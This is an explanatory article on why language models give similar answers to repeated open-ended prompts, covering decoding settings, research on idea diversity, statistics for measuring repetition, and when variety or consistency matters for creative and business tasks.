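# How alike a language model's repeated answers are, and what that means for creative work and decisions

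## What it means for repeated answers to be alike

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An open question, such as a request for a story, a slogan or a product idea, has many acceptable answers. But when people ask the same model the same open question many times, it tends to give much the same answers. Computer scientists call this homogeneity or mode collapse (in statistics, the mode is the most common value). Researchers in marketing and management also study it, because firms now use these models to look for ideas.

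*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for ten new fitness products. One list looks inventive, but if the model gets the same request in a hundred separate sessions, with no memory carried between them, the lists start to converge on the same needs and kinds of product. Each list would be acceptable by itself, and the repetition shows only when someone compares them, which a person who asks once has no reason to do.

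A prompt is the text that the user types. A sample is one answer drawn from a model, in a fresh session unless stated otherwise, and a pool is the whole set of answers to one prompt. Likeness is a property of the pool, so nobody can judge it from a single sample.

### How a model draws an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. To produce a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a routine called the decoder draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and uses the extended text to compute probabilities for the next one. This repeats until the answer, called a sample, is complete.

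Training sets the model's weights in two phases. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but, as Anthropic notes, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and, typically, human preferences. People rank two or more texts, and the training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they ranked higher. Both phases affect the probability of every token, and researchers suspect that both contribute to the convergence.

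Two settings change the odds after the model has computed them. The first is temperature, written *t*. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*q*(token) = *p*(token)^(1/*t*) ÷ the sum of *p*^(1/*t*) over all tokens

At a temperature of *t* = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Raising *t* above 1 makes them more even, and *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) notes that they approach a uniform distribution as *t* grows without limit. Lowering *t* below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and near zero the decoder takes the most probable token each time.

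With the second setting, top-p, the decoder draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains that cutting off the many tokens a model rates as unlikely keeps the text coherent, because the model's estimates are least reliable for those tokens.

Suppose a model has written "My idea is a smart" and only four words can follow. The table shows their rounded probabilities under different settings.

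| Next word | *t* = 1 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| band | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| rope | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| kite | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

The chance of "kite" rises from one in twenty to about one in eight at the high temperature, and top-p removes it altogether. "Mat" is still the most likely word in every column. Temperature changes how large the most likely word's lead is, but never which word it is.

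Most users get a good deal of randomness by default. La Rosa finds that default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0, and that 1.0 was the documented default for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces in July 2026. So the sameness does not arise because randomness has been turned off. Raising the temperature can also reduce accuracy. When it went from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the thirteen models that La Rosa tested lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on a multiple-choice test, mostly because their output reached the length limit or never stated an answer.

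Users can no longer adjust temperature on some of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before answering. This applies to every request to GPT-6 Astra, because that model always reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the same parameters can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

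### The same idea in other words

A language model's repeated answers can express the same ideas even though the model samples each token at random. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that different sequences of tokens may express one idea, while a distinctive approach may depend on only a few tokens. The chance of getting an idea is the sum of the chances of all the texts that express it, so an idea with thousands of plausible wordings can take up most of the total probability even when each wording is rare.

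*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) describes text generation as a walk down a branching tree and measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. With a branching factor of only 1.2, the next token is nearly settled most of the time. Even so, the tree for a 200-token answer has about 1.2^200 endings, or roughly seven million billion texts, so two samples will almost never match word for word. But if one early fork decides the idea, and four samples in five take the same branch there, most samples will be variations on one idea.

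Raising the temperature has little effect at such a fork. If the favoured branch has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 lowers the favourite to about 0.74. The same change makes unlikely choices more probable at every other token in the answer, including those that keep it grammatical, so the wording can start to break down before the ideas become much more varied.

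Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 answers from 15 models to a request for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The answers also included many rarer comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, and some offered several metaphors at once. The models could produce these less common ideas but seldom did.

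There is also some evidence that a model can settle on content before the decoder has drawn the words for it. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that candidate rhymes were already active inside the model at the break between the lines, and that it built the second line to end in "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude wrote the line word by word, without much forethought. A couplet is very different from a product idea, and rhyme is an unusually strong constraint, but the finding makes it plausible that many of the later random draws only fill in content that is already fixed.

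Telling repeated wording from a repeated idea is harder for a computer than for a reader. The usual tool is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model produces from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows serves as a similarity score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

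Deng and colleagues give two examples of how the score can mislead. Two people suggested eating more fruit, in different words, and their suggestions scored only 0.37. Two ideas from a model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app.

The embedding's result can be defended here. A kettlebell with sensors and a jump rope with sensors are different products, but a sceptical reader might call them one idea applied twice. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) defines an idea as a novel match between a need and a solution, such as a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds down, for people who want to dress up and still walk home in comfort. On that definition, the kettlebell and the jump rope are different solutions that may well meet the same need. The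 number of ideas in a pool therefore depends on how finely they are divided, which anyone counting them has to decide first.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were. The ratings depended mainly on the answers' content, but form had a separate effect. After comparing 18 models, the researchers concluded that the models' answers are similar in content but worded differently. A reader who skims for layout and phrasing could easily miss that similarity.

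### Within a session, between sessions, between models

Answers can repeat one another in three places.

Within a session, a model's early ideas influence its later ones. If a list of fitness products opens with a device that tracks progress, the next nine entries may also involve sensors and analytics. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, a term from the psychology of human creativity. The mechanism is easy to trace in a model, because the probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it.

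Two fresh sessions share no text except the prompt, so when their answers agree, the agreement comes from the model's own probabilities. The hundred converging fitness lists are one example. On a smaller scale, OpenAI cautions in its guidance that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions.

Different models can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked many models for a short description of a range of slim, boldly designed iPhone cases. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from separate companies, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, though that is less surprising because they belong to the same family.

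These forms of sameness can occur separately. A model might list ten unrelated products, but the same ten in every session. In a group of hobbyists, one person's ideas might all be about birdwatching and another's all about video games, so each list is narrow but the lists have little in common. A remedy for one form of sameness may therefore not fix another. Asking for ten ideas that are as different as possible may vary the ideas within one session without stopping the next session from returning the same ten. Using a second model helps only to the extent that its most frequent answers differ from the first model's.

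### A good answer and a varied pool

Similar answers can still be good. Terwiesch and colleagues treat each new idea as a draw from a distribution of quality, and point out that someone developing a product cares about the best draw, because they can discard the weak ones at no loss. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of draws, the average quality and the spread in quality. In their comparison, the model's ideas had a higher average quality than people's, judged by customers' intention to buy, and were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, even though they were less diverse as a set.

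Both results can hold because quality and variety are different things. Fifty versions of one excellent jump rope have a high average quality but amount to one idea, and if the market doesn't want jump ropes, all fifty fail. Variety isn't useful without quality either, since strings of random words would differ greatly from one another. Geng and colleagues therefore count diversity only among answers that meet a quality threshold, which they set at 95% of the average quality of the answers the model gives when asked directly.

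### Who meets the problem

People who use a model to brainstorm encounter the similarity between its answers most directly. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had typed into GPT-4, and found that 15.2% asked for brainstorming or ideas and 58% for creative writing of some kind. If someone wants a single birthday toast, it doesn't matter that a stranger gets a similar one, but a person who asks the model for new ideas every week may notice that it has started repeating them.

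A manager who commissions work may receive similar answers without using a language model directly. Suppose five agencies each submit a campaign that looks fresh, but all five have given much the same brief to the same model. The manager has paid for five attempts and may have received something closer to one. Unlike someone brainstorming with the model, the manager cannot see the prompts and has to infer the overlap from finished work that different people have polished.

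An analyst may be falsely reassured when a model repeats its answer. Suppose she asks a model in five fresh sessions whether a company should enter a new market, and it recommends going ahead each time. This shows that the model strongly favours that answer to that prompt. It is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement among five independent advisers would be, because all five answers come from the same training and share the same blind spots. For the same reason, a sixth session would add very little.

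## Deciding whether a job needs variety

Whether similar answers are a problem depends on how they will be used. A designer who asks a model for fifty product ideas may keep only one. A safety engineer who asks how a machine could fail wants every distinct answer, including the odd ones. An insurer that lets a model answer customers wants everyone who asks about the same policy to get the same correct reply.

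How useful a second, similar answer is depends on which of these jobs it is for. The designer wants the single best idea, so a near-copy helps only if it improves on the original. The engineer needs to cover a field, so a near-copy adds nothing, however good it is. The insurer needs consistency, so the model should produce near-copies.

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task's objective, and groups tasks accordingly. If the objective is factual correctness, variation in the substance of the answers counts as error. If it is safety, variation counts as a lapse, because a model should refuse a dangerous request however someone phrases it. If users want something new or engaging, variation counts as creativity. If the objective is to represent people fairly, sameness is the problem, because a model that keeps describing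 the majority leaves everyone else out.

Jobs that depend on correctness or safety therefore need consistent answers, and representation is a kind of coverage. Creative work can be either a search job or a coverage job, but Dhingra's scheme does not distinguish between the two.

A single request can also call for both consistency and variety. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and safe doses should be the same in every answer, while the options should include medicines, therapy and other treatments. Dhingra offers no general rule for resolving such conflicts, but here the user can ask the model to keep the facts the same and vary only the options.

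*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks more finely, by which differences a user would find meaningful. The table lists six of its eight types.

| Request | Difference that matters |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None, since only one answer is correct |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct country |
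| How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method that reaches the same total |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements, such as tone or theme |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view of what makes a good gift |

### When sameness is a virtue

Asking for variety does harm when a question has only one correct answer. Jain and colleagues drew five answers to each of 344 prompts from each of five models. On prompts of this kind, higher temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average, so at least one had to be wrong.

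A model that can complete a task once may also fail to complete it every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. Programs checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed. Qwen3.8-27B had a 52% success rate on a single attempt. It succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 11%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks.

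The 89% figure matters when someone can check every attempt and keep a good one. When a company gives each customer only one attempt, the 52% matters instead, because a customer whose refund went wrong isn't helped by other attempts that would have worked.

Even here, only the result has to be the same. Dhingra notes that two programs can differ in syntax as long as they compute the same thing, and the checks that Li and colleagues used accept any route to the correct records. Nor is consistency enough by itself, since a chatbot that always quotes the wrong refund period is perfectly consistent. It does make the mistake easier to find and correct, which is one reason businesses value reproducible answers. Dhingra points out that companies treat inconsistent replies from a commercial chatbot as a compliance failure, and that several legal frameworks require high-stakes uses of AI to be traceable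 and auditable. (Drawing several answers in order to vote on them or average them is a separate use, in which the errors need to differ.)

### Covering a field of options

A coverage job fails when an important option is missing. If each fresh session returns one idea, and a particular idea has probability *p* of appearing in a session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

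An idea with a 1% chance of appearing in each session has only an 18% chance of turning up in 20 sessions, and it takes about 300 sessions to raise that to 95%. Most of those sessions would return ideas the user already had. Higher average quality doesn't make up for a missing idea.

Even a company that intends to make money from only a few ideas has a reason to start with a varied set of ideas rather than fifty versions of one jump rope. Terwiesch and colleagues note that the payoff of an early idea is very uncertain, so innovation managers build portfolios instead of betting on a single idea.

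A single answer can also contain the variety. Dhingra distinguishes between giving different answers across repeated samples and including several perspectives in one answer, and reports that current models tend to do the latter. If an answer about a policy dispute sets out all the main positions fairly, getting the same answer in the next session does no harm. Repetition becomes a problem when there are too many possibilities to fit in one answer, as there usually are with product ideas.

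### Searching for the single best idea

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) contrasts innovation with manufacturing. A manufacturer would rather make 100 good units than one exceptional unit and 99 that have to be scrapped, but a company looking for a new product would usually prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 merely good ones. Terwiesch and colleagues, who write that "variance is your friend", take their three factors behind the best idea from this paper: number, average quality and variance.

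Girotra and colleagues add a fourth factor, the ability to recognise the best idea. They tested the account on 44 students, who invented fitness products and products for student rooms. In one condition, groups of four worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, called hybrid, people worked alone for the first ten minutes. Panels of judges then rated all 443 ideas.

The hybrid groups produced about 28 ideas each, against 12 for the teams. On a ten-point scale of business value, the hybrid groups' average idea was only 0.27 points better, but their five best ideas were 0.85 points better, so comparing only the averages would have missed most of the advantage.

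Much of that advantage disappeared when the groups chose their own favourites. The five ideas that hybrid groups picked scored 4.63, compared with 4.77 for the teams' picks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scores are close to the groups' overall averages. The hybrid groups still scored higher on customers' intention to buy, but by a smaller margin than for the best ideas generated.

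### How correlation lowers the expected best

Girotra and colleagues assume independent draws in their proofs. If a model's ideas are similar, their quality may rise and fall together, which would make twenty of them less likely to include an exceptional one than twenty unrelated ideas.

For normally distributed quality, this loss has a simple formula. Suppose every idea has the same mean and standard deviation (sd), and every pair has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. The expected quality of the best of *n* ideas is

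mean + sd × √(1 − ρ) × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* independent standard normal draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how results for equally correlated normals follow from the independent case.

The factor √(1 − ρ) comes from splitting each idea's quality into a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026), a statistics paper, writes equally correlated standard normals in this form:

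*X*ᵢ = √ρ × *Z*₀ + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*ᵢ

All the *Z* terms are independent standard normals. *Z*₀ is the same for every idea, so it doesn't affect which idea is best, and its expected value is zero. The best idea is therefore the one with the largest *Z*ᵢ. The expected value of that maximum is *m*(*n*), which the factor √(1 − ρ) scales down. Multiplying the result by the standard deviation and adding the mean gives the formula.

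For product ideas, *Z*₀ could be how much customers care about home fitness, and *Z*ᵢ could be whatever makes one jump rope better than another.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the standard procedure of drawing *N* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In that procedure, the draws are independent once the prompt and the model are fixed. They are still correlated for the user, because the user doesn't know beforehand how well the ideas this model tends to produce will suit the job. *Z*₀ stands for that unknown fit, which all the samples share.

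### A worked example

In this invented example, a company can collect one idea each from *n* specialists or draw *n* ideas from a model. The specialists' ideas are uncorrelated, with a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's ideas have a higher mean, 0.5, and the same standard deviation, but their correlation is 0.6, so the factor √(1 − 0.6) is about 0.63. The values of *m*(*n*) come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that tabulates them up to *n* = 200.

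| Number of ideas, *n* | *m*(*n*) | Specialists' expected best | Model's expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.68 |

With one idea, correlation doesn't matter and the model leads by its full advantage in average quality, but with five it is only slightly ahead. The specialists overtake it at eight ideas, and their lead grows as the pool gets larger. The model is therefore the better source for someone who wants a handful of ideas, but not for someone who wants twenty and can tell which is best.

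### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that ideas with similar content are also similar in quality. Girotra and colleagues defend it by arguing that an idea's quality depends on the need it addresses and the solution it offers, so ideas that share either one are likely to be similarly good. That is plausible, but details can matter a great deal. For example, two folding bicycles may have nearly identical descriptions even though one is much easier to fold.

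The evidence is mixed on whether ideas that are more alike also vary less in quality. In the student experiment, judges scored how closely each idea resembled the one before it. Greater resemblance was associated with a smaller spread in customers' intention to buy, but it had no effect on the spread in business value. In the comparison by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's ideas were less diverse than those of MBA students, but their quality had about the same standard deviation. If likeness had narrowed quality as much as in the invented example, the standard deviation for GPT-4's ideas would have been about 0.63 times the students', so the result counts against a loss that large, at least for that task. The result is not decisive, because each idea's score averaged only about 20 ratings, and rating noise adds to the spread of both pools and makes them look more similar.

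Embedding similarity and quality correlation measure different things, so a similarity of 0.6 does not imply that ρ is 0.6. The value of ρ is therefore a guess until someone measures quality. If they measure the spread of quality within one pool, that figure already excludes the shared part and does not need to be multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

The other assumptions are easier to relax. Real specialists are probably at least slightly correlated, particularly if they trained together, and any correlation between them makes the model compare more favorably. Real pools also form clusters, so some pairs of ideas are much more correlated than others.

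The normal distribution may understate how good the best answers are. Girotra and colleagues use a wider family of distributions, including the Gumbel, which has a longer upper tail. The best of 100 independent draws is on average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean under a Gumbel distribution, compared with 2.5 under a normal one. If answer quality has a similarly long upper tail, a narrower spread lowers the quality of the best answer in a large pool by more than the example suggests.

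### When a better average or more samples make up the loss

With equal standard deviations and uncorrelated specialists, the model stays ahead as long as its advantage in average quality exceeds

sd × (1 − √(1 − ρ)) × *m*(*n*)

At a correlation of 0.6, the required advantage is 0.43 for five ideas, 0.69 for twenty and 0.92 for a hundred. It keeps rising, but slowly, so a model with a large enough lead in average quality could win at any pool size a company is likely to use.

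Comparing equal numbers of ideas is also unfair to the model, because its ideas are much cheaper. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars for each idea that people produce in a company, while another idea from a model costs almost nothing. In the example, 13 model ideas match ten specialists and 41 match twenty, so matching twenty specialists takes only 21 extra samples, which would cost very little. Matching fifty specialists, however, would take more than 200 samples, and the main cost would likely be having someone evaluate them all.

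Drawing more samples also doesn't change the part of the quality that all the ideas share. In the example, the standard deviation of that part is √0.6, or about 0.77, however many ideas the company draws. If the model's usual approach suits the job badly, the whole pool is worse. This risk matters more to a company with one product to launch than to one that runs many searches.

Average quality matters even more when a company is poor at judging ideas. Girotra and colleagues found that groups' rankings of their own ideas correlated at less than 0.2 with independent ratings. Suppose the company's judgement correlates at 0.2 with true quality within each pool, and its errors are also normally distributed. The expected gain from choosing then shrinks to a fifth of what perfect judgement would give. The company's pick has an expected quality of 0.31 from ten specialists and 0.69 from ten model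 samples, even though the best idea in the specialists' pool is better than the best in the model's. A company that cannot test its ideas before committing to one should therefore care more about their average quality than about their variety.

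## Measuring how alike the answers are

Most people whose work needs variety check how varied a model's answers are by asking a few times and reading the results. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended work such as writing stories or inventing film reviews. These researchers often generated five to ten outputs to get a feel for what a prompt produces, which one of them called an "impression test". When reading the outputs as a long block of text, they found it hard to say what the outputs had in common and what was missing.

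Even a clear overlap can be hard to judge. One researcher asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy's name was always Joe and the dog's was always Fido, and she wasn't sure whether that made the stories similar.

Reif and colleagues also tested how well people judge variety by eye. Online participants saw two sets of outputs from one prompt, drawn at temperatures 0.1 apart, and picked the more diverse set. They saw the outputs either as a plain list or as a diagram that merged shared words. The researchers counted the higher-temperature set as the right answer, although a small set drawn at a higher temperature isn't always more diverse. The 36 people who completed the task in both formats were on average 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram. The list worked better for detailed questions about 20 outputs, such as which name appeared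 most often.

Five answers are also too few to judge a model's variety, even when read carefully. Suppose a model has only 20 ideas for a prompt, all equally common. Five samples will all show different ideas 58% of the time, so a reader may well think the model never runs out of ideas. If another model gives the same idea 80% of the time, about a third of five-answer checks will show only that idea, and the reader may conclude that the model has no others. Larger samples reduce both errors, but Reif and colleagues caution that even hundreds of outputs can miss rare kinds of answer.

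### Drawing a pool worth measuring

A proper measurement has five steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the model version and the settings.
2. Draw samples in fresh sessions, the same number for everything under comparison.
3. Label the idea in each answer, or turn each answer into an embedding.
4. Compute one or more statistics for the pool.
5. Compare the result with a baseline.

Small changes to the prompt can alter how varied the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues gave two prompts to the same 13 models, "Write a metaphor about time" and "Write a metaphor involving time". The models' combined answers were modestly more varied with "involving". The researchers had started with 15 models, but the providers withdrew two before the second run. Recording the exact model version helps anyone who wants to repeat a measurement, though that version may no longer be available.

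Formatting instructions also affect how alike the answers are. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten versions of the prompt, 100 times each, for 12,000 responses in all. One version asked for single sentences with no titles or colons. This lowered the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points because the models reused the same phrasings.

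The number of samples needed depends on what the user wants to know. Haase and colleagues found that a model's average originality score settles quickly, but they advise at least 50 samples to see the full range of its answers and the occasional exceptional one. Fifty is also a reasonable minimum for measuring repetition. If the true share of the most common idea is 80%, an estimate from ten samples has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The margin falls to about 11 points with 50 samples and about 8 with 100.

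When a pool contains answers from several models, researchers should record which model wrote each one. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why with an example from ecology, in which two forests each contain the same 50 species of tree. In one forest every small plot contains all 50, and in the other every plot contains a single species. Counting species across the whole forest gives 50 in both cases. Similarly, a varied pool could come from models that each give varied answers, or from models that each repeat a different answer. The difference matters to someone who uses only one model, because they would get varied answers only in the first case.

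### Four statistics and a worked example

If the answers are represented as embeddings, the usual statistic is the **mean pairwise cosine**, the average cosine similarity across all pairs of answers. A pool of *n* answers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 answers give 1,225.

If someone has labelled the idea in each answer, three further statistics are available:

- The **share of unique ideas** is the number of different ideas divided by the number of answers. (Some researchers count only ideas that occur exactly once, which gives a lower figure.)
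- The **top-idea share** is the fraction of answers that express the most common idea.
- The **effective number of ideas** is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each idea's share of the pool and the sum runs over all the ideas.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a pool is spread. For *k* equally common ideas it equals ln *k*, so its exponential, the effective number, is *k*. A pool with an effective number of 3 is as spread out as one with three equally common ideas, however many ideas it actually contains.

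Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time. Eight compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a candle. There are three different ideas in ten answers, so the share of unique ideas is 0.3, and the top-idea share is 0.8. The entropy is

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64

and the effective number is exp(0.64), or about 1.9. The thief and the candle together add less than one idea's worth of spread, because they are so rare.

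Another measure is the chance that two answers picked at random share an idea. The eight river metaphors form 28 of the pool's 45 possible pairs, so the chance is 62%. The table compares this pool with two others of the same size.

| Ten answers | Share of unique ideas | Top-idea share | Effective number | Pairs that share an idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of one idea, two others | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 28 of 45 |
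| Five each of two ideas | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20 of 45 |
| Ten different ideas | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 of 45 |

The pool with one dominant idea and the pool with two equal ideas have almost the same effective number, but a user would experience them differently. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore consider the effective number alongside the top-idea share.

The mean cosine loses even more information. Suppose that two river metaphors typically score 0.85 and that metaphors with different ideas score 0.70. The mean for the ten answers is then (28 × 0.85 + 17 × 0.70) ÷ 45, or 0.79. Ten river metaphors with looser wording would have the same mean if every pair scored 0.79, even though they all share one idea.

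One advantage of the mean cosine is that the spread it measures can be split into a part within models and a part between them. Schaeffer and colleagues subtract the mean cosine from 1 to get an average dissimilarity, and compute this within each model and for the pooled answers of all models. (They include each answer's pair with itself, which changes the figures slightly.) Across 15 models and 12 topics for metaphors, the average was 0.191 within a single model and 0.341 for the pool. So a little over half of the pool's spread was present within the average model, and the rest came from differences between models.

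### Fifty answers to a hundred questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, published in October 2025, Jiang and colleagues followed this procedure up to the last step. They chose 100 open-ended queries from their collection and report detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered each query 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They then embedded the answers and computed the mean pairwise cosine for each set of 50. The mean was above 0.8 in 79% of the sets.

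They also checked that the queries were open-ended. Three human raters judged 89 of the 100 queries open-ended by majority vote. The raters often disagreed about how many good answers a query allowed, but about a third of their ratings put the number above 20. Queries that received at least one such rating had an average similarity of 0.800 across 42 models, compared with 0.837 for the others. The models' answers were therefore only slightly more varied when a rater thought the query allowed more than 20 good answers.

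Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each query, picked out the 50 most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model gave a distinct kind of answer, the count would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. Eight is well below 22, so the models were not interchangeable, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

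The paper's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### Two clusters, or one idea and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined that description in September 2026. They had 750 new answers of their own and obtained 2,150 of the earlier team's answers, which came from 43 models.

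Their first objection is that answers that form two groups on the plot may form many groups in the full space. Each embedding from the model that both teams used has 1,536 numbers. The plot was made with principal component analysis, which here keeps only the two directions in which the data vary most. Those two directions accounted for between 25% and 41% of the variation in the new data, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and only 18% to 19% in the earlier team's answers.

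Clustering algorithms sort points into groups automatically. Three standard ones, run on the earlier team's answers, found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. With deliberately coarse settings, two of the algorithms found exactly two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence is against two clusters. The results also suggest that these algorithms cannot determine how many ideas a pool of answers contains.

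In the more convincing test, which didn't use embeddings, the researchers had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to. As a check, a separate copy of the model that had not seen these labels read 100 answers from each pool. Its main label matched one of the recorded labels for all 100 new answers and 96 of the earlier ones. Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so this shows consistency more than correctness. But the task is simple, and anyone can check a label against the text.

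The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a thief in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors. In the earlier team's answers, the river's share was 90.2%, while weaving accounted for 3.3% and came behind the thief. Jiang and colleagues were therefore right that the answers were concentrated, and if anything they understated it. The labels show no second large group, although their plot suggested one.

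The effective number of ideas depended heavily on how the researchers treated answers that listed several metaphors. When they counted every comparison in every answer, the effective number for the new pool was 6.23, but among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor it was 1.86, close to the worked example above. For the earlier team's pool it was 7.11 with every comparison counted, but over a third of those comparisons came from one model that often listed several metaphors. Without that model, the number was 2.05. Anyone who reports an effective number should say how they counted lists. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a user who wants one metaphor per request.

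Time is also an unusually narrow subject. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any data and had the labelling model assign one core idea to each of 100 answers per topic. The table shows four of the topics, and its figures are averages over two rounds of sampling.

| Topic of the metaphor | Top-idea share | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| Time | 0.68 | 1.6 |
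| Travel | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| Nature | 0.23 | 4.9 |

The effective numbers exclude ideas with fewer than ten answers, so they understate the variety somewhat. The share for time is also lower here than in the count of rivers, because this labelling followed different rules. Even so, the difference between topics is large. Someone who measured only metaphors for time would badly underestimate how many different metaphors for nature the same models can write.

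### Choosing a baseline

A similarity of 0.8 means little without knowing what unrelated ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers from their whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most such pairs answer different queries, so one might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other a short essay on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same query would score higher, because they share a topic and much of its vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

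Schaeffer and colleagues propose a more demanding comparison, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To find such pairs, they had Claude Fable 5 label the ideas in answers to 15 prompts. For 50 prompts, they used a clustering algorithm to group the answers' embeddings and counted pairs from different groups as expressing different ideas.

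| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the apparent repetition is therefore similarity that any two answers to the same prompt would show. But the model's repeated answers are still more alike than that. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

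The new baseline also has weaknesses. The clustering version is partly circular, because the same embeddings define the groups and supply the scores. The labels come from the text alone and give nearly the same median, which is reassuring. But a labeller who splits ideas too finely will raise the baseline, because some pairs marked as different will be the same idea.

All the answers also came from language models, so any style that models share is part of the baseline. Shared style alone seems to add almost nothing, since answers to different prompts scored 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when two models did. It might add something when the answers are on the same topic, in which case the true excess is larger than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate.

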